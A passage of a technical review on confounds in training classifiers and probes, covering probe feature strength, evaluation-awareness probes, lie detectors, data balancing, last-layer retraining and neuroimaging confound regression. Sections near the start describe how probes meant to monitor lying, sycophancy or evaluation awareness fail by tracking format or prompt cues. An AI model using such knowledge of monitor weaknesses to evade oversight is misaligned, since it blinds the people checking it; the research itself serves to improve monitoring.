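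The study tested each of the 663 usable pairs with the correlation running in each direction, for a total of 1,326 contests. The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The study trained linear probes on the model's activations and also fine-tuned the whole model.

A single number per feature, its strength, predicted most of the outcomes. If D is the average log-odds on the test passages in favour of feature A over feature B, the model is

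D(A, B) ≈ strength(A) − strength(B)

The strengths work like chess ratings, where the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. Strengths computed from all pairs but one predicted the winning feature in the remaining pair 96.5% of the time for probes and 92.4% for fine-tuning. The ranking for probes was nearly the same in four other models.

For probes, strength is mostly a matter of how far a feature moves the average activation. Suppose that feature A shifts it by a vector a and feature B by a vector b, and that the two shifts add up. The training classes then differ by a + b, and a strongly regularised linear probe points roughly in that direction. A passage with A but without B lies (a − b)/2 from the midpoint between the classes, so its score is

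(a + b) · (a − b) / 2 = (‖a‖² − ‖b‖²) / 2

If a probe is trained to separate Spanish lies from English truths, the sign of its score on a truthful Spanish passage depends only on whether writing in Spanish or lying shifts the activation more. If Spanish shifts it by 3 and lying shifts it by 1, the passage scores +4 and the probe labels it a lie.

The strongest features included the language of the text and "leetspeak", in which digits replace some of the letters. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest, which is a problem for anyone who wants to monitor them with a probe. Making the losing feature more extreme hardly helped. Even when every sentence in a passage was an outrageous lie, the passage was still easy to mistake for a truthful one in the same style. Across all the features, greater intensity moved the probes' log-odds by 0.22 on average,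 while contests were often decided by a margin of 5 to 20. It changed the winner in one of 663 contests. Naming the intended feature in the prompt often steered fine-tuning towards it but barely affected the probes.

Breaking the total correlation did help. The study added a third combination to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature, and tested on the fourth. This gave the right result in 69% of cases. It usually failed when the difference in strength was above about 12.7, mostly for safety-related features such as lying. A third combination also makes a constant sample possible. For example, with Spanish lies, English truths and Spanish truths, a probe could be trained on the Spanish passages alone, where language can't separate the classes. The study trained on all three combinations together, so it doesn't show whether the smaller sample would have worked better.

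Its author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. An automated AI system ran most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author worries most about how the passages were generated. The ranking also held only partly with six correlated features instead of two. And "lying" here means that a passage contains false claims. A model may represent a falsehood it reads quite differently from one it tells, so the low rank of lying doesn't carry over directly to lie detectors.

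### Trying to remove a total confound afterwards

One alternative to new data is to subtract the nuisance from the representation. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took 250 problems from each of three benchmarks, which tested deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning respectively. A probe on the language model Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. Another probe identified the source benchmark equally well, because each benchmark covered only one type of reasoning and so the two labels were equivalent. They then used regression to predict the activations from the source, the number of answer options and the response length, and subtracted the prediction. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

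Sahoo and colleagues' conclusion that the separation was entirely due to format doesn't follow from their result. Each of the three types of reasoning came from a different source, so regressing on the source removes the differences between the types' averages, apart from a little that the regression's penalty leaves behind. If the model did represent deduction differently from induction, the subtraction would have removed that difference too. The result would therefore be the same whether the probe had relied on the format or the type of reasoning. Distinguishing between these explanations would require data with several types of reasoning from one source, or one type from several sources.

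### Matched pairs

Researchers who write their own examples can avoid the correlation from the start, by making pairs that differ only in the concept. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one frames it as an evaluation and the other as ordinary use. The probe's direction comes from the contrast between them. If the activation is roughly a task part plus a framing part, the task part cancels:

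(task + evaluation) − (task + use) = evaluation − use

The cancellation requires no regression and works even for task properties that nobody labeled. But it doesn't remove anything that comes with the framing, such as words that appear only in the evaluation prompts.

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, applied the idea to ambition, investigation, democracy and envy, with 8,296 to 15,350 examples per concept. They took sentences from old books as templates and had a language model imitate each one twice, once with the concept and once without it. They kept only the pairs whose two sentences a separate classifier labelled differently. In one pair for ambition, Jake aims "to reach a million followers this year", while Sarah needs "the followers to see this". The sentences have similar structures, but words like "aim" and "million" could still reveal which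 one contains ambition.

Probes on the model's first layer, which has not yet processed any context, were right only about half the time. This rules out very little, because the probes received only the last token, often a full stop or a quotation mark. A classifier that counts the words in each passage would be a better check. Abdelwahab and colleagues also ran standard controls with random labels and random inputs, but these don't detect confounds either. A probe that relies on the word "aim" would fail on random labels, just as a probe that relies on ambition would.

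### Separating evaluation from format

Devbunova's work shows more directly what changes when a confound is broken. Probes for whether a model is being tested usually learn from benchmark questions on one side and user conversations on the other. Benchmark questions have a fixed layout, often with lettered options, so a probe could succeed by recognising the layout. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, had a language model rewrite user questions in benchmark format and added the opening turns of a dialogue benchmark as informal test prompts. The table gives the share of prompts that probes on Llama-3.1-8B classified as evaluation:

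| Probe trained on | Benchmark questions | Informal test prompts | User questions | User questions in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark and user questions | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe had clearly learned the format. It didn't rely on length, because Devbunova had matched length between the two training sets. It didn't rely on formal tone either, because it still classified user questions correctly when they were rewritten in academic language.

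It is less clear what the second probe learned. Both kinds of user question came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations, and both kinds of test prompt came from elsewhere, so the source still predicted the label perfectly even though format no longer did. The probe could have reached these figures by recognising topics typical of ShareGPT. Devbunova also tried it on 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, and it classified none of them as evaluation. We would expect this from a probe that had learned its particular sources, though harmful requests may also just look like something a real user would send. Holding back one whole source of test prompts during training would better test what the probe learned.

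### Lie detectors

Lie detectors have other confounds besides format. Models normally learn to be honest, so a true answer is usually also the more likely answer and the one that follows instructions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on language models playing characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant.

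In the basic test, true answers follow an ordinary assistant prompt and false ones follow the character's prompt, so a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt. A second version therefore uses the character's prompt for both, which holds the prompt constant in the test data rather than the training data. A further test reverses the link between truth and compliance. For example, the model is told to answer in square brackets, but the correct answer is given in round brackets and the wrong answer in square brackets.

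The table shows the AUROC of five probes on Llama 3.3 70B. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means the probe nearly always ranks the false answer higher.

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt | Compliance reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
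| True statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Honest and dishonest answers to identical prompts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same kinds of statements, plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes were trained on data in which the prompt revealed the label, and they did worse than chance when it didn't. The third was trained on matched pairs and stayed accurate when the prompt was held constant, but it did worst of all on compliance. Both answers in each training pair had the same prompt, but honesty still correlated with agreeing with that prompt, because the honest answer repeated information from it and the dishonest one contradicted it.

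The last probe is von Klinski and colleagues' own. In a third of its training data, the prompt tells the model to answer incorrectly, so the true answer violates the instruction and is very unlikely. In the other two thirds, the true answer is still the compliant one, which puts κ at about 2/3 for truth and compliance. Evidently the two properties didn't have to be completely independent. The probe's perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising, since its training data was built to break the link between them. The rise from 0.885 to 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, because the training data contained no such characters. Part of that rise may come from training on chemical symbols, a topic missing from the simpler probe's data.

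A probe can pass the tests for known confounds and still do badly elsewhere. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on compliance and on the two other confounds that von Klinski and colleagues tested, but scored 0.171 on the characters with the same prompt. Something else must have caused the low score, and they don't know what.

### Matching sets instead of pairs

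Some concepts belong to the history of a text and can't be switched on or off by rewriting it. A benchmark is contaminated if its questions were in a model's training data, and a probe might detect this by separating seen questions from unseen ones. But many test sets take their seen texts from before a certain date and their unseen texts from after it, so topics and vocabulary differ as well. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, requires that someone with only the texts should be unable to tell the two sets apart better than chance. He gives three ways to approach this:

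- Randomly split one pool of questions before training and show the model only half. This is the only exact method, and it requires control over the training.
- Commission new questions that match the old ones in properties such as difficulty and number of solution steps.
- Use the training and held-out parts of the same corpus, after checking that they don't differ in date or topic.

Earlier results suggest how much the matching matters. Braun cites a contamination probe that had an AUROC of 0.698 on texts split by date, but only 0.540 and 0.519 on deliberately contaminated models, where the seen and unseen questions came from the same dataset. The models and texts also differed, so the matching may not explain the whole drop.

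His own probes found no contamination in any of four well-matched comparisons, or in the deliberately contaminated models. One result for the contaminated models had looked significant (p = 0.0075), but the p-value rose to 0.0745 once he allowed for the uncertainty in his correction for differences between the texts. Since these models had been trained on the questions, his failure to detect contamination shows that the method can miss it. It doesn't show whether the models represent familiar text differently at all.

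## Balancing all label combinations instead of fixing one

Holding the concept constant breaks its correlation with the task label because the concept no longer varies. The alternative is to let both labels vary but make them statistically independent, which is called joint balancing. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, define it as a change from the original distribution P to a new distribution Q:

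Q(X, Y, Z) = P(X, Y, Z) · P(Y) P(Z) / P(Y, Z)

X is the input, Y is the task label (y_m) and Z is the concept label (y_p). The fraction weights each example by the frequency its label combination would have if the labels were independent, divided by the combination's actual frequency.

In the 1,000 examples with evenly split labels and κ = 0.9, each cell would hold a quarter of the examples if the labels were independent. Each majority cell actually holds 45%, so its examples get a weight of 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56. Each minority cell holds 5%, so its examples get a weight of 5. After weighting, each cell counts as 250 examples.

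The labels in MultiNLI are less evenly split, and the weights look like this:

| | Examples | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, negation word | 11,158 | 0.44 | 4,885 |
| Contradiction, no negation word | 57,498 | 1.11 | 63,771 |
| No contradiction, negation word | 3,513 | 2.79 | 9,786 |
| No contradiction, no negation word | 134,006 | 0.95 | 127,733 |

After weighting, a third of the pairs are contradictions whether or not they contain a negation word, and 7% of pairs still contain one. Many researchers instead make all four groups the same size, which also makes the labels independent but raises the share of pairs with negation to half. The two methods give the same result only if both labels were evenly split to begin with.

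### Discarding, repeating and reweighting

Three common ways to balance the groups are to discard examples until every group is the size of the smallest, to draw examples from small groups more often during training, and to multiply each example's loss by a weight. The last two have the same effect on average.

With unlimited data, all three would lead to the same classifier, but with limited data they can differ a lot. For example, giving examples more weight doesn't move a maximum-margin boundary, but discarding some of the points on the margin can. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) concludes that reweighting only affects such a classifier when combined with regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights or early stopping.

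They found a similar pattern in neural networks. When they restricted the models to weak regularisation, average worst-group accuracy on four benchmarks fell by 12 points if they drew all groups equally often, but by only 1.5 points if they discarded examples. Stopping early also makes the two methods more alike. They estimate that the model had seen only 44% of the majority examples by the time training on CelebA stopped.

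*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data lowers the worst group's error for maximum-margin classifiers when the data have heavy tails. Intuitively, a larger group has more extreme points, which push the boundary towards the smaller groups.

### Balancing only the classes

Class balancing equalises the task labels but ignores the concept, so it does not balance the two jointly. In the 1,000 examples above, each class already has 500 members, so class balancing would change nothing and κ would stay at 0.9.

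When the classes are unequal, the effect of subsampling the larger class depends on which class contains the small groups. Waterbirds has 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds. Cutting the landbirds to 1,113 leaves only about 56 of the 184 that appear on water, and *The Group Robustness is in the Details* reports that this lowers worst-group accuracy. In CelebA, the small group, blond men, is in the smaller class, so the same procedure keeps all 1,387 of them and raises worst-group accuracy.

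Repeating examples of the smaller class made worst-group accuracy collapse in long training runs on CelebA and CivilComments, probably because the models memorised the few repeated examples. CivilComments is a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, and the concept is any mention of an identity such as a religion.

Class balancing can even make the concept less balanced. Schrouff and colleagues describe a dataset in which a quarter of the examples are positive. The concept is present in all of the positive examples and a third of the negative ones, so in half overall. Once the classes are equal in size, it is present in two thirds of the examples.

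In *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, Hackstein and Bender (2025) trained an image network to recognise smiles from 100 positive and 1,000 negative photographs. Balancing the classes in each training batch raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 77.2% to only 77.6%. Further training on edited photographs, designed to reveal what the network relied on, raised it to 89.6%. Some of that gain may come from extra information, because a classifier trained on better data labelled the edited photographs.

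### Seeing both concept values

Discarding down to four equal groups leaves 200 of the 1,000 examples, compared with 100 for a constant-concept sample with equal classes. On real datasets the comparison often goes the other way:

| Dataset | Four equal groups | Better concept value, equal classes |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 14,052 | 114,996 |
| CelebA | 5,548 | 45,760 |
| Waterbirds | 224 | 368 |

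The smallest group limits the size of a jointly balanced subsample, but a subsample that keeps only one concept value can exclude that group. In MultiNLI, keeping only the pairs without negation words leaves eight times as many examples.

Joint balancing penalizes the classifier for using the concept. Suppose the task features give the correct answer a score of 2 on every example. The logistic loss is then ln(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.127. Now suppose the classifier also adds 1 to the score for "contradiction" when there is a negation word and subtracts 1 when there isn't. In a sample with four equal groups, the loss falls to 0.049 on half of the examples and rises to 0.313 on the other half. The average rises to 0.181, so training pushes the concept's weight back towards zero.

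In a constant-concept sample, the bias can cancel the shift, so the loss stays at 0.127 and there is no such pressure. With joint balancing, the small model with one task feature reaches the correct 84% in all four groups without special treatment of the bias.

The penalty also works if the concept has no feature of its own. If half of the sentences in each class are padded, a classifier whose score changes with padding will make more errors in training, so it has to learn a direction that padding doesn't affect.

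Joint balancing doesn't guarantee that a probe will ignore the task feature. The data in the four-point example are already jointly balanced, yet the maximum-margin probe uses the task feature. Fixing the task label avoids this problem here. The two points with a positive task label, (1, 1) and (1, −3), differ only in the concept feature, so a probe trained on them gives the task feature no weight. But its boundary lies halfway between them, at a concept feature of −1, so it passes through (−1, −1), one of the points left out of training.

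### Four ways the data may have come about

Whether joint balancing works depends on what caused the correlation. Schrouff and colleagues describe this with causal graphs, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. They divide the input into a part connected only to the task label, a part connected only to the concept, and an entangled part connected to both.

In the first graph, the task label causes the task part of the input and the concept label causes the concept part. The two labels are correlated only because they share a hidden cause. A picture of an animal fits this graph if the species determines the animal's shape and the habitat determines the background.

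The second graph reverses one arrow so that the input causes the task label, as when the text of a review influences whether readers find it helpful. The third adds a second attribute that separately affects the input and is correlated with both labels. In the fourth, the entangled part isn't empty, so some feature of the input depends on the task label and the concept together.

They built a dataset for each graph. Three use images of handwritten digits, and the task is to tell whether the digit is below 5. The concept is whether a band of coloured noise at the top of the image is red or blue. In the correlated version, the band was red for 95% of the low digits and 10% of the high ones. The fourth dataset uses Amazon reviews, in which common words such as "the" have the suffix "xxxx" or "yyyy", and the task is to predict whether readers voted the review helpful. The results were:

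| Data | Training | Accuracy on own distribution | Accuracy on uncorrelated data | Worst group, uncorrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | correlated | 0.937 | 0.717 | 0.380 |
| Digits | jointly balanced | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.836 |
| Reviews | only classes balanced | 0.658 | 0.558 | 0.092 |
| Reviews | jointly balanced | 0.574 | 0.583 | 0.399 |
| Digits, second attribute | jointly balanced | 0.769 | 0.647 | 0.555 |
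| Digits, entangled colour | jointly balanced | 0.903 | 0.672 | 0.000 |

Joint balancing worked for the plain digits. A new linear layer could no longer predict the colour from the network's representation (0.486 accuracy, compared with 0.996 after correlated training). But both training sets had 30,000 images, so the experiment doesn't measure the harm from discarding data.

When both models were tested on the same uncorrelated reviews, the jointly balanced model did slightly better overall than the class-balanced one and much better in the worst group. Schrouff and colleagues describe the drop from 0.658 to 0.574 as a large loss of accuracy, but the two figures come from different distributions, and the class-balanced model could use the suffix to reach 0.658. Balancing does have a real problem in this graph, but the drop isn't good evidence for it.

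In the third case, the second attribute was a green cross on the left or right of the image. Balancing the digit label against the colour weakened the correlation between cross and colour from −0.60 to −0.16, but the cross still predicted the digit label, so the network used it.

In the fourth, the band was blue if the digit was high or the concept was present, and red otherwise. A red band therefore always meant a low digit, even though the digit and concept labels were independent. In the test data the colour depended only on the concept, and the network misclassified every high digit with a red band. Its accuracy on the other three groups must have averaged about 90%.

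### The conditions for success

Schrouff and colleagues prove that the best classifier on jointly balanced data ignores the concept, and is equally accurate however strongly the labels are correlated, if the original data meet two conditions:

- Within each class, the task part of the input has the same distribution whether or not the concept is present.
- Once the concept is known, the rest of the input carries no further information about the task label or the task part.

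The plain digits meet both conditions. The reviews violate the first, and the green cross and the entangled colour violate the second. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so balancing may also work for data that violate them.

The trained model must also come close to that best classifier. This requires a representation from which its final layers can separate the task from the concept, which balancing can't ensure.

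### The same cases with the concept held constant

The first condition is also one of the conditions under which a sample with a constant concept gives the right accuracy estimate. The second ensures that only the task part of the input helps predict the task label within such a sample. Keeping only the images with red bands should therefore work for the plain digits, except that the classifier isn't penalized for reacting to blue.

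The green cross would cause the same failure as before. Among images with red bands, it still predicts whether the digit is low, and training on the sample does not discourage the network from using it.

With the entangled colour, the effect of fixing the concept depends on which value one keeps. If the concept is always present, every band is blue and the network has to learn the shapes of the digits. If it is always absent, the band is blue for high digits and red for low ones, so the network can tell them apart by colour alone. Joint balancing mixes the two halves, so colour remains a partly reliable clue. Someone who knew how the colour was assigned would choose the first half, but one couldn't tell from the label counts alone which half to keep.

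The reviews are the subtlest case. Take 400 of them, 100 for each combination of good or poor text with the first or second suffix. Because of a hidden common cause, readers find 90% of the reviews helpful if they have good text and the first suffix, 50% if they have one of the two, and 10% if they have neither. The best rule that ignores the suffix predicts "helpful" for good text and is right 70% of the time:

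| Sample | Accuracy of the text rule |
|---|---|
| All reviews | 70% |
| Four equal groups | 74% |
| First suffix only | 70% |
| First suffix only, equal classes | 74% |

Joint balancing overstates the accuracy because it selects examples partly by their task label, which the text and the hidden cause both influence. A sample with a single suffix avoids this problem if its classes are left unequal, but it then contains 140 helpful reviews and 60 unhelpful ones, and this skew can make the classifier react to the suffix. The usual repair is to equalise the classes, but in a task where the input causes the label, this also leads to overstated accuracy.

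### Combining balancing with a penalty

Adding a penalty that makes the model's output similar with and without the concept can reduce these failures or make them worse. Schrouff and colleagues found that a moderate penalty, applied within each class, greatly improved performance on the worst group when the concept was the entangled colour. With the green cross, it reduced worst-group performance to chance, probably because the model then relied entirely on the cross.

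For the reviews, they required similar outputs across all reviews instead of within each class. This worked on the original data, where text and suffix were independent, but worked less well after joint balancing made them dependent. Routinely balancing the data before trying another method is therefore risky.

They also tried to diagnose a case where the causal graph is unknown. An image network trained on a balanced CelebA sample of 4,096 photographs had a worst-group accuracy of 0.674, compared with 0.314 after training on correlated data. Pretraining raised it to 0.726, still well below the average accuracy of 0.874. When they added the penalty to training on the correlated data, worst-group accuracy fell to 0.146. They take this as a sign of another confounding attribute, as with the green cross, but the diagnosis is tentative because worst-group accuracy varied widely between runs (a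 standard deviation of 0.172).

### Group subsampling on standard benchmarks

Idrissi and colleagues compared simple balancing with group DRO, the method by which Sagawa and colleagues minimise the worst group's loss. They gave each method 50 random settings and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. The test results for the worst group, in percent, were:

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
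|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Equal classes, by discarding | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 |
| Equal groups, by discarding | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Equal groups, by repeating | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

Discarding data to equalise the groups did about as well as group DRO on three of the four benchmarks, and an epoch took 5 minutes instead of 39. On Waterbirds, it did so with 224 of the 4,795 training images. The images came from a small set of birds and backgrounds, and the network was pretrained, so this is weak evidence of how far one can shrink the data for a harder task.

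MultiNLI, the running example here, is the exception. Splitting its three classes by whether negation words are present gives six groups. The smallest has 1,521 examples, so equal groups leave 9,126 of 206,175. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that negation is too rare to dominate what the model learns, and that removing such a mild correlation doesn't help enough to make up for the lost data. They didn't try a constant-concept sample, which could keep 172,494 pairs without negation words in three equal classes.

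The improvement from equal groups depends heavily on the baseline. On CelebA, it is 6 points over their standard training, which reached 79.7%, but 39 points over the 46.9% that Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) report for standard training without group labels in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Much of the difference is probably due to tuning, since choosing models by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered the results of standard training by 15.6 points across the four benchmarks and those of group subsampling by 10.4.

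### Retraining only the last layer

Joint subsampling wastes most of the data if the whole network has to learn from what is left. Kirichenko and colleagues avoid this by training the network on all the data first. They then throw away its last layer and train a new one on a held-out set with equal groups, averaging the weights from ten random balanced subsets. Worst-group accuracy, in percent, changed as follows:

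| | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 46.9 | 74.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Last layer retrained | 88.3 | 92.9 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

The figures for CivilComments aren't comparable with those in the previous table, because this version treats each identity separately. On MultiNLI, retraining the last layer did almost 6 points better than training the whole network on equal groups. This suggests that the encoder benefits from the examples that subsampling removes.

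The method works because standard training often teaches the encoder the task features, even if the last layer relies on the concept. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained on balanced data reached 94.7% on the grey images.

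Retraining the last layer has limits. In another experiment, each image had an easy digit in its top half and a car or truck in its bottom half. When the digit always matched the vehicle, a new last layer could not recover the vehicle well, apparently because the encoder had not learned enough about it. The new layer can also still use the concept. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied the method to medical data and found that it can help the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

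Some researchers had reported gains from retraining the last layer even when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that the held-out examples led the new layer to a better maximum-margin solution. Their tests didn't support this, because the layer was still far from that solution even after ten times the usual number of steps.

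They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both stages, keeping the amount of data fixed. Retraining brought significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. Better balance also explains the gains from a method that gives more weight to examples the first model gets wrong. These examples come disproportionately from the minority groups, so the method balances the groups without needing group labels.

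In *ShortcutProbe*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang also try to do without concept labels, which are expensive and can miss subtle cues such as particular pixels. They search the representation for directions that lead examples of different classes to the same prediction, then retrain the last layer not to rely on them. This method could help against attributes that nobody thought to label, but it provides no concept labels for defining a minority group or a spuriousness score.

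### Whether equal groups are the best target

Equal group sizes don't always give the best worst-group accuracy. On MultiNLI, Hill and colleagues found that it fell as the groups approached equal size. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the average accuracy over four groups for 117,649 mixtures of them, assuming normally distributed features. Equal groups gave 92.1%, but a tenth of the mixtures reached at least 91.8%, including some that were far from balanced.

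They then trained networks on 343 mixtures for each of four datasets, and many did as well as equal groups or better. With so many models, some would do better by chance. They also derived a rule for which groups to enlarge first. In one test with artificial bird images, using this rule to decide how often to repeat examples raised worst-group accuracy from 36.6% to 54.1%, compared with repeating them until the groups were equal. (Their figures for discarding contain an error, since they give ordinary undersampling a higher accuracy in its worst group than on average.)

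A mixture that gives good accuracy can still produce a classifier that relies on the concept. If the task and concept labels remain correlated, the best classifier for that mixture will usually make some use of the concept, even if this lowers accuracy on balanced test data by only a few tenths of a point. Keeping the labels independent is therefore the better way to measure what accuracy is possible without the concept, even where another mixture scores slightly higher.

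The main experiments by Pan and colleagues and by Hill and colleagues used ResNet-50 and BERT, which are small compared with current language models. There is some evidence from slightly larger networks. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* found that larger pretrained models generally had better worst-group accuracy, but only with suitable class balancing. Schrouff and colleagues trained vision transformers with 17 to 690 million parameters on balanced CelebA data, and a linear layer could still detect gender in every model's representations.

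## How discarding examples biases and blurs the estimate

Subsampling changes both what the classifier can learn and which examples researchers measure its accuracy on, and the kept examples may be easier or harder than the rest. Brain imaging researchers have studied this problem in detail. They train classifiers to infer from a scan, for example, what someone is looking at or whether the person has a disease. A confound is an unwanted property related to both the label and the scan. It corresponds to the concept, although it is often a continuous quantity such as age or head motion.

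### Gender and brain size

*How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2019) trained linear classifiers to predict gender from structural brain scans of 122 women and 95 men. Men have larger brains on average, so a classifier can do well by measuring size instead of local differences in brain structure. The correlation between gender and brain size was 0.59 or 0.65, depending on the tissue measured. Size alone predicted gender with an F1 score of about 0.8, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

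They discarded people until the correlation was no longer significant (p > 0.1), which left 117 people for the grey-matter data and 131 for the white-matter data. They then used cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the others.

Many of the scores rose, especially for grey matter, although losing the size cue and almost half the data should have lowered them. The discarding didn't remove the correlation completely, since with 117 people a correlation of up to 0.15 would pass the test, but a leftover correlation can't explain an increase. Snoek and colleagues found that the new classifiers did significantly worse on the discarded people than on the kept ones, so the discarded people were harder to classify.

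In a simulation with one feature and 1,000 examples, subsampling raised accuracy from 58.9% to 80.1%. The classifier got 75% of the discarded examples wrong, compared with 20% of the kept ones. This is an extreme case, chosen from 1,000 simulated datasets because it had the largest increase in accuracy.

### Why the hard examples go first

A small model shows how this happens. Let g be +1 for men and −1 for women, and s be +1 for large brains and −1 for small ones, with a correlation of 0.6 between them. Among 1,000 people, evenly split on both, 800 follow the correlation (large-brained men and small-brained women) and 200 break it. The scan provides one feature:

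x = g − 0.6 · s + noise

The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Overall, x is uncorrelated with brain size. Men have higher values of x and larger brains on average, but within each gender x is lower for people with larger brains, and the two effects cancel. The average of x is only 0.4 for large-brained men, close to the boundary at zero, and 1.6 for small-brained men. For women, the averages are -0.4 for those with small brains and -1.6 for those with large brains.

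The correlation exists because the 800 outnumber the 200, so removing it means discarding 600 of the 800. But these are the people whose brain size pulls the feature towards the wrong side:

| | Before | After | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the correlation | 800 | 200 | 65.5% |
| Break the correlation | 200 | 200 | 94.5% |
| Accuracy on everyone | 71% | 80% | |

The boundary stays at zero, and accuracy rises only because the mix of people has changed. If larger brains were associated with higher values within each gender, the large-brained men would be easy to classify, and discarding them would lower accuracy. This fits another simulation by Snoek and colleagues, in which subsampling gave higher accuracy than not controlling for the confound only when the features shared little of their information about the label with the confound. When the features contained almost no signal,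 accuracy after subsampling stayed at chance.

Whether subsampling biases the estimate depends on what is being estimated. In the model, 80% is the correct accuracy for a population in which brain size and gender are unrelated, and 71% is correct for the original population. Discarding people at random within each combination of gender and brain size doesn't change how hard that combination is to classify. Comparing the kept and discarded people can't show whether the estimate is biased, because the two groups contain different mixtures of the combinations. Snoek and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that subsampling is an inappropriate way to control for confounds.

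Their benchmark also favoured the alternative, regressing the confound out of the features, because they defined the true signal in the simulated data as the correlation with the label that remains after such a regression. Regression was therefore almost bound to match it.

### Regressing the confound out

Confound regression fits a line that predicts each feature from the confound, then subtracts the prediction. When Snoek and colleagues did this on the whole dataset before cross-validation, the scores fell below chance in all the white-matter analyses and some of the grey-matter ones.

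In the extreme case where the confound is identical to the label, men and women both average exactly zero on every feature after the subtraction. If one man whose value is above zero is left out of training, the remaining men average slightly below zero. The classifier then learns that men have lower values than women, so it labels the omitted man a woman. The same happens to each other person when they are left out. In the simulations with 1,000 random features and a confound perfectly correlated with the label, accuracy was 0%.

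Estimating the line from the training part alone and subtracting its predictions from both parts fixes this. Random data then gave chance accuracy, as it should. On the real scans, the score was about 0.70, compared with up to 0.85 without control. Local differences therefore predicted gender less well than brain size alone.

Balancing can go wrong in the same way. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with four runs, each containing condition A and condition B once. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two. Suppose the measurement is always 10 in the first trial and 20 in the second, whatever the condition. If A came first in the test run, B came first in two of the three training runs, so the classifier learns that A goes with 20 and B with 10. The test run has the opposite pairing, so accuracy is again 0%.

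To avoid this, researchers can split the data first and balance the training and test parts separately. With thousands of examples and a real signal to learn, the effect should be negligible. Görgen and colleagues also recommend running the same analysis on the confound alone, which here is the concept label. If the classifier then scores above or below chance, the balancing has failed.

Even the corrected regression has two weaknesses. First, it can remove task information along with the confound. With a two-valued concept, the regression is the same subtraction that LEACE applied to the task feature in the two-feature example, where it made a clean classifier use the concept in reverse. Second, it can make the confound easier for nonlinear classifiers, which include neural networks, to use. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) used the label itself as the confound and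 regressed it out of data on a bank's customers, estimating the regression from the training data only. A decision tree's AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.98, when it should have fallen. It still rose, from 0.48 to 0.99, when they first shuffled the features to remove any information about the label.

The regression had put the label into the features. For example, if a feature takes only whole numbers and the regression subtracts 0.30 from it in one group and 0.31 in the other, the decimals identify the group. A linear classifier can hardly use them, but a decision tree can. Small neural networks also improved after the regression, on seven of ten benchmark datasets.

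Real confounds are weaker than the label itself, but the problem may still arise. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports that predictions improved slightly after removing sex, age and education, and attributes the gain to such leakage. *Controlling for effects of confounding variables on machine learning predictions* (Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues, 2020) proposes leaving the features unchanged and calculating afterwards how much of the predictions' success the confound can explain.

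### Subsampling only the test set

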